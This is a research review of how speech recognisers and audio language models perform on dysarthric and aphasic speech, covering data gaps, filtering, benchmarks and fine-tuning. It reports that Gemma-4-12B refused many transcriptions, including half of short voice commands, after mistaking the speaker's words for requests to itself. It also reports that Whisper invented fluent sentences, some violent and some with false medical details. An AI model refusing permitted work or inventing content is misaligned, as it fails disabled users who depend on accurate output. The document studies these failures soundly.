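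Researchers can't easily check how well the Speech Accessibility Project's data covers older speakers. According to its *FAQ on using our data*, the project publishes participants' ages only as overall statistics, so researchers can't test the speakers over 75 separately. Parkinson's mostly affects older people, so the corpus probably includes many older speakers. But few or none of them are healthy, so the data can't show how age alone affects speech.

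Both projects accept only adults. *My Voice Library* describes a plan to record Australians aged 8 to 18 who have cerebral palsy and dysarthria. Many such children rely on switch scanning, which is 15 to 20 times slower than normal speech.

### Languages other than English

Muller and colleagues assembled 61 corpora in 17 languages, and 31 of the corpora contain dysarthric speech. English accounts for 64% of the dysarthric speakers and 77% of the hours.

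| Language | Dysarthric speakers | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,325 | 912.1 |
| Mandarin | 75 | 114.2 |
| Akan | 38 | 23.2 |
| Spanish | 106 | 3.6 |
| German | 26 | 1.2 |
| French | 3 | 1.0 |
| Portuguese | 7 | 0.4 |

These totals do not closely follow national wealth. Akan, spoken mainly in Ghana, has nearly four times as many hours as Spanish, German, French and Portuguese combined. This is partly because some European corpora contain only brief clinical tasks. One Italian corpus, recorded from people with ALS, consists of held vowels and rapidly repeated syllables, which are useless for testing a speech recogniser.

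Even so, all 38 Akan speakers have cerebral palsy, so the collection has nothing from an Akan speaker who has Parkinson's or has had a stroke. Qwen3-ASR, the recogniser that Muller and colleagues adapted for their tests, covers 30 languages but not Akan, Ga, Luganda, Swahili, Tamil or Slovak, so even people with typical speech can't use it in those languages.

Small corpora make errors hard to measure as well as hard to fix. Muller and colleagues had too little dysarthric speech in Hungarian, Italian and Dutch to both train and test on it. They used it for training, so they have no error rate for new speakers in those languages. In Mandarin they could test on seven people. The character error rate was 33.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 60%, which is too wide to show whether the system is usable.

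Their inventory is incomplete. For example, it lists no dysarthric speech in Japanese, but Martin and colleagues report that Project Euphonia recorded 76 Japanese speakers with atypical speech, along with 38 speakers of Spanish, 14 of French and 4 of Hindi. These 132 people make up only about 4% of Euphonia's speakers.

### Why so few recordings exist

These speakers are few and differ widely from one another. Even within the Parkinson's release, one person produced 16 syllables' worth of speech in two seconds and another produced four. A third made about ten attempts at the first sound of "grocery". When a project sorts its speakers by language and condition, the groups become very small. In Muller and colleagues' grid of 15 languages and six categories of condition, 57 of the 90 cells were empty.

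Recording also takes effort, especially for people who find speaking tiring. Project Euphonia originally asked most participants for 1,500 phrases. Jiang, Tobin and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset*, equate 175 recordings with an hour or more of a participant's work. At that rate, the full list would have taken at least eight and a half hours. They cut the list to 300 phrases after research showed that 20 minutes of speech could be enough to adapt a recogniser to one person. They also removed phrases that were too hard to pronounce and some that focused on physical mobility.

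The Speech Accessibility Project asks participants for 350 to 400 phrases and 50 to 80 longer spoken answers. Its staff train a spouse, housemate or adult child to help where necessary. They also check that participants have a good internet connection, can limit background noise, and have enough motor and cognitive function for the task. These checks help produce usable recordings, but they make it harder for people with dementia, people without a helper, and people in noisy care homes to take part.

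The Speech Accessibility Project pays participants up to $180 in Amazon credit and caregivers up to $90, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. But the project found that many potential participants had not heard of it or did not trust it, sometimes because of bad experiences with earlier research. Nearly 15 organisations that already served the groups it wanted to recruit put it in touch with 4,500 people, and nearly 2,000 enrolled.

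The others did not necessarily refuse. In the Parkinson's phase, the project turned away 463 of the first 746 registrants because their speech was within normal limits. This suggests the people who come forward most readily are often the least affected.

Communities can also do the recording themselves. *Our Collective Voices* describes how StammerTalk, a group of Chinese speakers who stutter, worked with researchers to collect 50 hours of Mandarin from 72 people, more than twice the length of UA-Speech. In *Govern With, Not For*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that weak protection of contributors' rights discourages marginalised communities from giving their data. If they are right, that is a reason to favour projects that the community helps to run.

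State privacy laws prevent the Speech Accessibility Project from recruiting residents of Illinois, Texas or Washington, even though its own university is in Illinois. The three states have about 15% of the US population. The restriction was still in force when the project updated its home page after September 2025. It excludes some willing speakers, but there is no obvious reason why it should exclude people with one disorder or level of severity more than another.

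Privacy is harder to protect for people with rare conditions, so researchers can safely reveal less about them. Four of the corpora that Muller and colleagues gathered contain one person each. A corpus description ordinarily gives the country, condition, recruiting institution, protocol and date, which could let somebody with the institution's patient list identify that person. Muller and colleagues therefore published only the language and the type of condition.

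Many people would also refuse to contribute to a corpus that anyone could copy for any purpose. Older projects often responded by forbidding commercial use, which protected the speakers but kept their voices out of commercial products. The Speech Accessibility Project allows commercial use, but requires every user to promise not to identify participants and to delete the recordings of anyone who withdraws.

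Someone then has to transcribe what each person said. In the first competition's data, annotators marked the words they had guessed. The organisers gave competitors both the original transcripts and a processed version, which removed these marks and put "UNK" wherever an annotator had given up. If a recogniser correctly transcribed a word that the annotator had guessed wrongly, scoring against the processed version would count it as an error.

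Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of transcript mistakes for nine people with Down syndrome, whose transcripts had needed more correction than most. Scoring against corrected transcripts lowered the word error rate for seven of them, by 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points, and raised it slightly for the other two. Training on the corrected transcripts made no consistent difference. But all nine had mild impairments, and most corrections were to punctuation and capital letters, so the experiment provides little evidence about speech that transcribers can't understand.

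Project Euphonia avoided most of the transcription work by having people read phrases whose text was known in advance. But people speak less precisely when they choose their own words, and may be harder to understand, so a corpus of read phrases makes everyday speech look easier to understand than it is. Scripted recordings also still need checking. Martin and colleagues left Hindi and Japanese out of an evaluation because they had no speech therapists fluent in those languages to review the transcripts.

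There is less direct evidence that companies neglected these users because they expected little profit. No company has published a decision not to record them. Voice assistants were on sale for years before Project Euphonia began, and Google then kept its recordings to itself, though participants can now choose to share theirs with the Speech Accessibility Project. But five competing companies later paid for a common corpus, which suggests that cost and duplicated work had been part of the problem. Restrictive licences have also limited access to the data. In the inventory by Muller and colleagues, 28 of the 30 corpora with only healthy speakers are open to anyone, while open licences cover 8% of the hours of dysarthric speech. Excluding the Speech Accessibility Project, which is large and restricted, the figure is 31%.

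### How automatic cleaning removes the same people

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. They use programs to discard bad examples, and these programs can misclassify an unusual voice as a bad recording.

A speech detector decides whether a recording contains speech. Jiang and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf detector on 825,000 Euphonia recordings, and it marked about 8,000 as containing no speech. Speech therapists listened to 596 of these and heard speech in 47.7%. Mistakes were most common for people who had had their larynx surgically removed and for people with vocal cord paralysis, multiple sclerosis or Down syndrome.

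The 47.7% figure is the proportion of the detector's "no speech" results that were wrong. If the sample was representative, the detector wrongly rejected about 3,800 recordings, or less than half a percent of the total. Nearly all the recordings contained speech, so even rare mistakes made up a large share of the rejections. Jiang and colleagues compare the figure with a precision of 80% for typical speech in noise. But precision is the proportion of "speech" results that are right, so the comparison doesn't show that the detector performs worse for atypical speakers.

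In a second, more persuasive test, Jiang and colleagues ran two speech detectors on 32,000 recordings from 20 people with the worst-affected conditions. The first would have discarded about 4,000 recordings and the second about 500, an average difference of 175 per person. The researchers had picked people likely to have trouble with the detectors, and did not report how many of the discarded recordings were empty. But both detectors processed the same recordings, so the difference came from the choice of software. Because of these results, Jiang and colleagues use no speech detectors to prepare Euphonia's data. The Speech Accessibility Project has a person listen to every recording it distributes.

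Checking only the recordings that remain can't reveal this kind of loss. Martin and colleagues judged the automatic checks in their later, multilingual collection to be highly effective because therapists found few technical faults in the recordings that passed, but that review would not have included speech the checks had wrongly rejected. Muller and colleagues found a similar loss in their own testing. Their software skipped any file it could not open, and because of faulty file paths it had silently left out the real dysarthric recordings in eight languages.

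Another common filter checks the captions on collected videos by having an existing speech recogniser transcribe each clip, then drops clips where the two texts differ too much. This removes mistimed or unrelated captions, but also correct captions of speech that the recogniser can't yet transcribe. In the baseline test by Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues, one recogniser had a word error rate of 3.4% on typical speakers and 36.3% on people with Parkinson's. If a developer used that recogniser to drop every clip with more than 20% disagreement, nearly all the typical speech would remain but much of the speech from people with Parkinson's would be lost, even if every caption were perfect. The next recogniser would then be trained mainly on voices that the previous one could already transcribe.

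Developers of language models filter text in a similar way. One method is to train a classifier to tell edited writing, such as books and encyclopedia articles, from ordinary web pages, and then keep the pages that most resemble the edited writing. A human reader can understand a message such as "my benfits stopt and i dont no why", but the classifier would probably give it a low score because it doesn't resemble edited writing, and would filter it out with the spam that the developer wanted to remove.

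This loss is harder to audit than the loss of recordings. Project Euphonia had its speakers' diagnoses, so Jiang and colleagues could see whose voices the detector rejected. Web pages carry no record of how well their authors read and write. A developer could instead collect messages from adults in literacy classes, with their permission, run the filter on the messages and count how many it keeps.

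## Recognition tests on dysarthric speech

In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood ran eight commercial services on the same 732 utterances from the TORGO dataset, whose eight dysarthric speakers have cerebral palsy or ALS. Four were conventional speech recognisers, including Whisper large-v3 and AssemblyAI. The other four were language models that accept sound as well as text: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None had been adapted to the speakers.

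| Severity | Speakers | Lowest word error rate | Highest word error rate | Perfect transcripts | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 87.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 42.7% | 5.4% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 9.9% | 27.8% |

The last two columns combine the results from all eight services. A total failure is a transcript with at least as many errors as there were words spoken.

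For mild dysarthria, the leading services made one or two errors per hundred words, which is within the normal range for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service had an error rate above 51%. The services transcribed about one in ten severely dysarthric utterances perfectly and failed completely on more than one in four, so a user could not tell in advance whether the next sentence would work.

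Error rates varied widely among speakers with the same severity label. Averaged over the services, they ranged from 49.3% to 77.5% for the four speakers labeled severe. The choice of service mattered nearly as much. One severe speaker had an error rate of 36.3% with AssemblyAI, lower than a moderate speaker's 38.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

There were so few speakers that the figures for each tier could change a lot with different participants. TORGO's creators assigned the severity labels without using a standard clinical assessment. The speakers did not all read the same sentences, and one speaker in the severe tier supplied only 20 utterances. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from about 1% to more than 50%.

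Other features of TORGO probably make the services look better than they are. The corpus has been public since 2012, and companies rarely publish full lists of their training data, so some services may have trained on these recordings. Some of the text, including "Banana oil!" and "usually minus several buttons", comes from the Grandfather Passage, which speech therapists have used for decades and which appears on many websites. A decoder that has learned the passage can complete a sentence from a few clear sounds. The speakers also read aloud into a head-mounted microphone in a laboratory. Everyday error rates for severe dysarthria may therefore be even higher, and the near-perfect results for mild dysarthria may not hold in a noisy kitchen.

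Recognisers seem to have improved on the TORGO corpus. *Co-designing the integration of voice-based conversational AI and web augmentation* describes an earlier test in which services from IBM, Google and Microsoft had error rates of 80 to 90% on the corpus's least intelligible speech. Some of the improvement could come from exposure to the corpus, and the two tests may not have used the same utterances.

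TORGO also includes seven people with typical speech, but Alsayegh and Masood did not score them. They also left out utterances of one or two words, although many device commands are that short. The *EasyCall corpus* (2021) helps fill both gaps. It tested two recognisers on commands recorded by Italian speakers with and without dysarthria. One had an error rate of 6.55% for the healthy speakers and 61.9% for the dysarthric speakers. The other's rates were 27.35% and 135.26%. These recognisers are now old, but both groups were tested with the same systems on the same kind of task, which a fair test of the claim requires.

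The *EasyCall* team also point out that a person who can't pronounce "st" may say "top" for "stop". A recogniser that writes "top" has transcribed the sound correctly but got the command wrong. If the device accepts only a short list of commands and "top" isn't one of them, its designer could have it choose the closest command.

### Wrong languages and the effect of a prompt

When speech was hard to make out, the language models sometimes produced fluent but wrong transcripts. One speaker with severe dysarthria read "The misguided souls have lost their way", and GPT-4o transcribed it as "The soldiers have lost." Another read "Usually minus several buttons", and GPT-4o produced "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks like Welsh. Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence.

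GPT-4o switched to another language on 38 of the 284 severely dysarthric utterances, and GPT-4o Mini on 54. Alsayegh and Masood then added a prompt asking for a verbatim transcript in English, which cut these outputs to 11 or fewer for each model. The error rate on severely dysarthric speech fell from 60.1% to 52.9% for GPT-4o and from 66.0% to about 55% for GPT-4o Mini. A short instruction worked nearly as well as a long one describing dysarthric speech.

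A rough calculation supports their view that less language drift was the main reason. Suppose a transcript in the wrong language has an error rate of 100%, and the same utterance has an error rate of about 53% when the model keeps to English. Reducing the number of wrong-language transcripts from 38 to between 11 and zero would then account for 4.5 to 6.3 of the 7.2 percentage points by which GPT-4o's error rate fell. The speech was the same in both conditions, so about an eighth of GPT-4o's original error rate came from a default setting that a developer could change with one sentence.

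Gemini models rarely drifted into other languages, and the prompt did not help them on severe speech. On moderate speech, the longest prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate from 22.5% to 27.1%. No prompt brought the error rate of any of the four language models below 50% on severe speech. The exact figures describe models as of September 2025 and may not hold for those released since.

### A larger test with clinicians' ratings

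Moure and colleagues used 11,218 recordings from 437 participants in the Speech Accessibility Project. Clinicians had rated features of each recording, such as imprecise consonants and breathiness, from 1 (normal) to 7 (most severe). The researchers tested 25 recognisers and audio language models on the recordings, including several released in 2026. Qwen3-ASR, a small dedicated recogniser, did best, with a word error rate of 13.4%, and Whisper was close behind at 14.4%. Gemma-4-12B, a language model about seven times the size of Qwen3-ASR, had a rate of 41.2%. Across all the systems, size barely predicted accuracy.

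| Average severity rating | Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 (from 2020) | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,519 | 29.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 35.6% | 12.6% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 71.2% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| 4 | 142 | 77.5% | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 94.6% | 80.5% | 73.6% |

Whisper and Qwen3-ASR made about three times as many errors at level 3 as at level 2, which Moure and colleagues call the steepest decline. The rise from level 4 to level 5 is just as large for these two systems, but it is based on only ten recordings. The test therefore confirms with hundreds of speakers that errors rise sharply with severity, but it provides little evidence about the most severe speech.

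The severity ratings come from clinicians, unlike TORGO's labels, but they are still coarse. One person rated each recording, and the average mixes features that affect recognition with others that may not, such as hoarseness. The rank correlation between average severity and Qwen3-ASR's errors was 0.42. For intelligibility alone, it was 0.49, on the smaller set of recordings with that rating. Much of the difference in errors between recordings therefore has causes other than rated severity.

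Qwen3-ASR's error rate varied by diagnosis: 7.3% for people with Parkinson's, 17.6% for ALS, 22.7% for Down syndrome and 33.3% for cerebral palsy. Differences in severity probably explain some of this variation, but errors also rose most steeply with severity for cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. The Down syndrome figure comes from only 21 speakers.

These results can't be extended to deaf speakers, because neither TORGO nor the Speech Accessibility Project recruited them as a group. Deaf speech is also easy to overlook when researchers count only dysarthria. For example, the Dutch corpus COPAS includes 29 speakers with hearing impairment, but Muller and colleagues omit them from their dysarthria inventory.

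### Telling the system the diagnosis

Clinicians can often understand a patient better if they know what to listen for. Moure and colleagues tested whether the same information helps audio language models. They gave ten models each recording with three different prompts. The first only asked for a transcription, the second added the speaker's diagnosis and advice such as to expect slurred words, and the third also included the clinicians' ratings of that recording.

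The diagnosis and advice did not lower any model's error rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. With the full clinical profile, the error rates of five models changed by less than one point, and those of the other five rose by about 5 to 20 points. For example, the rate for Voxtral-Small, an open model from the French company Mistral, rose from 13.9% to 18.9%.

They then tested Voxtral-Small with other text in place of the correct profile:

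| Text in the prompt | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Request to transcribe only | 13.9% |
| Correct clinical profile | 18.9% |
| Profile of a speaker with a different diagnosis | 19.0% |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 17.0% |
| Extra transcription instructions of the same length | 15.3% |

The correct profile was no better than a false one, and unrelated text caused much of the same increase in recognition errors. Most of the effect came from adding text to the prompt, regardless of its content.

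When the prompt included clinical information, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings, up from 2.4% without it. It refused 52% of short commands to a digital assistant. The model treated the recorded command as a request to itself and replied that it could not fulfil it, which would be especially frustrating for someone who relies on voice control. The recordings had not changed, so the refusals came from how the system handled its instructions.

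### Training on similar speakers

Moure and colleagues also fine-tuned Voxtral-Small, which tests the missing-data explanation more directly. They divided the 437 speakers into five groups and tested each group with a version fine-tuned on the other four, so no version transcribed a voice it had trained on. Fine-tuning reduced the overall error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%.

| Diagnosis | Speakers | Recordings | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
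|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's | 249 | 7,504 | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| ALS | 70 | 1,594 | 18.3% | 5.9% |
| Down syndrome | 21 | 358 | 25.7% | 15.2% |
| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 1,762 | 34.7% | 18.0% |

Training on recordings of other people with speech disorders thus removed about half the errors. This is strong evidence that a shortage of suitable data causes much of the gap. It also means much of the information was still in the sound, since the model could not otherwise have learned to recover it.

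But the number of recordings doesn't fully explain the error rates. There were more speakers and recordings for cerebral palsy than for ALS, yet the final error rate for cerebral palsy was three times as high. Speakers with cerebral palsy may differ more from one another, or may pronounce words less distinctly. On the 21 most severe recordings, the fine-tuned model still had an error rate of 61.6%. The model had so few examples of such speech to learn from that we can't tell from this result whether the errors come from a lack of training data or from information missing in the speech itself.

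Some of the improvement may also have come from the model learning the sentences. According to Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues, each participant in the project's Parkinson's phase read one of ten standard prompt lists, which means many participants read the same commands. Moure and colleagues kept the speakers in the training and test groups separate but do not describe keeping the sentences separate. They also did not test the fine-tuned model on typical speech. Training on the same commands might have improved its recognition of typical speakers too, so the gap between the groups may have narrowed less than the table suggests.

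A version of Voxtral-Small trained with clinical profiles had an error rate of 6.6%, practically the same as without them, and it did equally well with correct and false profiles. In a smaller Gemma model, correct profiles beat false ones by at most half a percentage point. Training stopped the extra text from making recognition worse, but neither model learned to make much use of the clinical details.

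On recordings where the ordinary fine-tuned version of Voxtral-Small got more than 40% of words wrong, the version with profiles had an error rate 11.7 points lower. Moure and colleagues conclude that clinical context is most valuable for the hardest speech. Chance could produce much the same pattern. If researchers pick the recordings on which one system did worst, a second system of equal quality will usually do better on them because it makes different mistakes. It will also tend to do worse on the recordings where the first system did best, as the version with profiles did. A fairer test would choose the hard recordings without looking at either system's errors.

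### Comparison with human listeners

In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) compared human listeners with speech recognisers on read and spontaneous speech from one Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria. The listeners had an average word error rate above 70%, as did Whisper large-v3, Google's Chirp 3 and Omnilingual.

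At first sight this counts against the missing-data explanation. But the listeners, like the recognisers, may simply have lacked practice with that voice.

Fine-tuning on the speaker's own recordings reduced the recognisers' error rate to somewhat above 23%, lower than the listeners' rate. For this one speaker, then, the listeners' failure was a poor guide to what a machine could learn. About two-thirds of the recognisers' original errors could be corrected from the sound, unless the recognisers had mainly learned the speaker's usual words and sentences. The remaining errors could come from information lost in the speech or from too little speech to train on.

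Listeners also vary too much for a small panel to set a reliable limit. In *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria*, a case report on an Italian patient, 12 rehabilitation professionals tried to identify single words. Their accuracy ranged from 38.5% to 73.1%.

In tests with more speakers, recognisers tend to do worst on the voices that people also find hard to understand. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria* (Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues, 2026) compared five recognisers with 168 adult listeners on the speech of 20 children with cerebral palsy. For four of the recognisers, accuracy correlated strongly with the listeners' accuracy. Those recognisers could still be far worse than people on every child, because a correlation shows only that the children rank in a similar order. But it suggests that some recognition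 errors come from real losses of clarity in the speech, in addition to any caused by unfamiliar accents or recording conditions.

Unfamiliar speech can cause recognition errors even when it is clear. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues cite a study of English speakers without disabilities in which word error rates ranged from 1.1% to 7.4%, depending on how closely the speech resembled the training data. Even the highest of these rates is far below those for severe dysarthria.

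### The trend since 2008

Zheng and colleagues repeat a comparison from Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues, in which the best error rates fell fivefold for typical speech but only threefold for dysarthric speech between 2008 and 2023.

The difference looks smaller in the original data. The error rate on UA-Speech fell from 69.2% to 17.8%, a factor of 3.9. The curve for typical speech also combines two corpora, starting with Switchboard, which contains telephone conversations, and later including LibriSpeech, which has much less noise. Part of the fivefold improvement therefore came from an easier test.

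IPM Newsroom's *U of I project aims to make voice technology more accessible* puts the best 2023 error rate for typical speech at 1.4%. A fivefold fall to that rate implies a starting rate of about 7%. By these figures, the error rate for dysarthric speech was about 10 times the typical rate at the start and 13 times at the end, although the difference shrank from about 62 percentage points to 16.

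UA-Speech is also a poor guide to everyday use. According to *Cross-lingual Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Improved Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2022), each speaker reads three blocks of 255 single words: 155 that appear in every block, including digits, computer commands and common words, and 100 that are new each time. Researchers usually train on two blocks and test on the third, so the training data already includes the same person saying about 61% of the test words. A rate of 17.8% under these conditions is weak evidence of how well a recogniser will transcribe a new speaker's sentences.

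Its severity tiers also differ from TORGO's. Five untrained listeners wrote down each speaker's words, and the speaker's tier depends on the percentage they got right. The lowest tier therefore contains speakers whom strangers mostly can't understand.

The recordings that Moure and colleagues used allow a cleaner comparison, because old and new systems transcribed the same speech. From wav2vec 2.0 to the newer Whisper, the error rate fell by a factor of 5.7 at severity level 1 (the mildest), 2.8 at level 2, 2.0 at level 3 and 1.6 at level 4. Nobody had adapted either system to dysarthric speech for this test. General progress in speech recognition thus reduced errors proportionally much more for mildly affected speakers than for severely affected ones.

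Measured in percentage points, however, the gap between levels 1 and 4 narrowed slightly, from 48 to 43, because the error rate fell by 24 points at level 1 and by 29 at level 4. But a speaker at level 4 still has to correct nearly every second word with Whisper, while a speaker at level 1 has to correct about one in 20, which makes dictation practical for many purposes.

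## Recognition tests on aphasic speech

In aphasia, unlike dysarthria, speech may sound clear but contain the wrong words. Someone describing a picture may say "dog" for "cat", swap the sounds within a word, invent a word or abandon a sentence halfway. Pauses can be very long. *SONIVA database* (Sanguedolce, Price and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of speech from British stroke survivors. Transcribers used three codes for pauses of up to ten seconds and wrote down the exact length of longer ones.

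A decoder is biased toward likely text, so it can correct a dysarthric speaker's "poon" to "spoon", but this bias is less helpful in aphasia. If a speaker tries to say "kettle" and produces a made-up word that sounds a bit like "candle", the decoder may well output "candle", which the speaker neither said nor meant.

### Disagreement over the correct transcript

Word error rate is measured against a reference transcript, and aphasic speech can have several reasonable ones. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, give the example "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball". A transcriber could write down all 13 items, or remove the fragment, the filler and the repeated phrase, which leaves "He wanted to, they were having a ball". A recogniser that produces the short version has an error rate of $5/13$,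 or 38%, against the full one, while a recogniser that faithfully produces the full version has an error rate of $5/8$, or 63%, against the short one.

The team asked six people with aphasia, all from a Boston University support group, which kind of transcript they preferred. All six chose the shortest, and they strongly agreed that it best reflected what they had meant to say. Some thought a fuller version would help track their progress in speech therapy. A clinician making a diagnosis also needs the errors left in.

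Auditors usually clean the reference and the system's transcript in the same way before comparing them, but what they remove still affects the results. With only fillers removed, Amazon's service had an average error rate of 25% on aphasic speech, and OpenAI's Whisper had 26%. With fragments and repetitions also removed, Whisper's rate was 23% and Amazon's was 24%. Whisper sometimes leaves out repeated words on its own, which counts as an error only if the reference keeps them.

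None of this cleaning corrects a wrong word. If a speaker says "dog" but means "cat", a transcript with "dog" is accurate but misleading. It can also be hard to tell what the speaker said. Six trained transcribers coded the same ten recordings for Sanguedolce and colleagues. Their agreement was above 0.9 on most measures, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.31 on sound errors.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

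*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of speech recognisers and aphasic speech, examines text that the recogniser invents. The researchers used nearly 40 hours of English interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, including about 23 hours from speakers with aphasia. The speakers talked about their lives, described pictures and retold fairy tales. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023.

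Whisper's invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and where Whisper had produced more words than the speaker had said. They then checked these segments by hand. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the May transcript added an instruction to dip sticks in egg wash.

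The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because their method misses invented text that was identical both times Whisper transcribed a segment, and they did not count transcripts in the wrong language.

Whisper invented text in 312 transcripts of those segments, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19% of the 312, false names, relationships or health details in 13%, and false authority, such as a website address or a video presenter's sign-off, in 8%. Some transcripts had more than one kind of harm. One speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". The 38% may not apply to other kinds of conversation, because a decoder has more opportunity to produce violent text when it continues a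 story about a rescue than when it continues a request to change an appointment.

Whether speakers with aphasia fared worse depends on how one counts. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the average length of the segments:

| | Aphasia | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 5,335 | 7,805 |
| Segments with invented text | 92 | 95 |
| Share of segments | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Per hour of recording | 4.0 | 5.6 |
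| Per 1,000 words spoken | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Segments from speakers with aphasia lasted twice as long and contained fewer words. Whisper therefore invented text less often per hour of their recordings, but nearly twice as often per word they spoke. The rate per word seems the fairer measure for someone trying to get a message across.

The difference in the share of segments is statistically significant, and it was slightly larger (1.8% against 1.1%) when the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other characteristics. But it is imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Even that interval treats the segments as independent, although each person supplied about 30. A study would need around 9,000 segments per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, and about ten times as many if invented text became ten times rarer in both groups.

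Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were responsible. On average, 41% of an aphasic segment contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% of a control segment. But within each group, segments with invented text were only slightly more silent than the others (42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for controls). In their regression, an increase from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds of invented text by about 28%. That could account for part of the gap between the groups, but silence is a poor predictor of which segments will contain invented text.

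The researchers also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI and found no comparable made-up text. The comparison favours these services because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, and another service could have failed on different ones. Still, the result shows that a recogniser can process these recordings without making up sentences.

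### How a pause becomes a sentence

Bayes' rule splits the decoder's choice of the next word into its fit with the text so far and its fit with the sound:

$$P(w\mid\text{text},\text{sound})\propto P(w\mid\text{text})\times P(\text{sound}\mid w,\text{text})$$

where $w$ is the next word and "text" is everything already written. Whisper's decoder does not calculate the two factors separately, but the formula shows what happens in a pause. Room noise fits every word about equally badly, so the second factor hardly distinguishes between them, and the first one decides.

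In Koenecke and colleagues' test, Whisper transcribed "Cinderella danced with the prince and" and then added "Thank you for watching!" Such an error may begin when the speaker stops to search for a word. Whisper works on 30-second windows and fills shorter clips with silence, so most of the window may be empty. After transcribing the speech correctly, the decoder should output the marker that ends the transcript, but it can instead output any word that could plausibly follow. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that stopping is what the decoder does worst, because it was trained to write fluent text. The decoder predicts each word partly from the text so far, so one wrong word makes others that fit it more likely.

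The fault lies in the model and its training, and its developers can reduce it. Missing information from the speaker is not the cause, because the correct output for silence is nothing.

A reader has little chance of noticing invented text. Ordinary recognition errors often leave a clue, so a person who reads "orchestra violence" can guess that it should be "violins". But an invented sentence may follow an accurate one, in good grammar and on the same subject, so that only the recording would reveal the mistake. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), a paper on reducing the problem, points out that reviewers can usually recognise text invented during speech, but that text invented over silence is harder to catch.

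Invented text is especially worrying in medicine. When one AphasiaBank speaker described a viral illness, Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". A doctor who found a more believable drug name in a consultation note would have no reason to doubt it, and a patient with aphasia might struggle to read the note or explain what was wrong with it. Mei and colleagues cite an Associated Press report that Nabla, a transcription tool built on Whisper, had processed over seven million doctor's visits. That figure doesn't measure how often the tool invented text, and neither AphasiaBank study examined real patients' notes.

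### What has changed since 2023

Koenecke and colleagues sent the 187 segments to Whisper again in December 2023, and only 12 still produced invented text, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. In the spring, 83% of the transcripts of these segments had contained invented text, so chance cannot explain the drop. An update to Whisper in late November probably caused it.

Mei and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the first study's, published a larger audit in 2026 using transcripts collected in October 2023, before that update. They found invented text from Whisper in 53 of 4,342 aphasic segments (1.2%) and 3 of 1,843 control segments (0.2%), and none from five other services. These counts are not comparable with the first study's, even though the gap looks much wider. The first study left out text in another language, which 35 of the 56 cases here involved. Only two of the 56 were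 believable continuations of what the speaker was saying.

The search method probably also exaggerated the gap. The team checked by hand only the 1,198 segments with the worst scores on standard accuracy measures. Aphasic segments averaged 27 words, while control segments averaged 100. An invented sentence of ten words worsens the score of a short segment far more than that of a long one, so the search was more likely to miss inventions in control speech.

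In February 2024, researchers tested possible causes by altering 241 recordings. Adding loud noise throughout a recording or cutting it off mid-sentence significantly increased invented text, but adding ten seconds of silence at the beginning did not. Silence alone may therefore not be enough to trigger the problem. However, the experiment did not lengthen the mid-sentence pauses that are typical of aphasia.

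Whisper still produces text for recordings that contain no speech. Zolkepli found in 2026 that the large-v3 model produced words for 62% of 42 clips of room noise, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, report 87% for the same model on their own clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 40%. The rate depends on the clips, and none of these figures measures the risk for an aphasic speaker, whose recordings contain speech as well as pauses.

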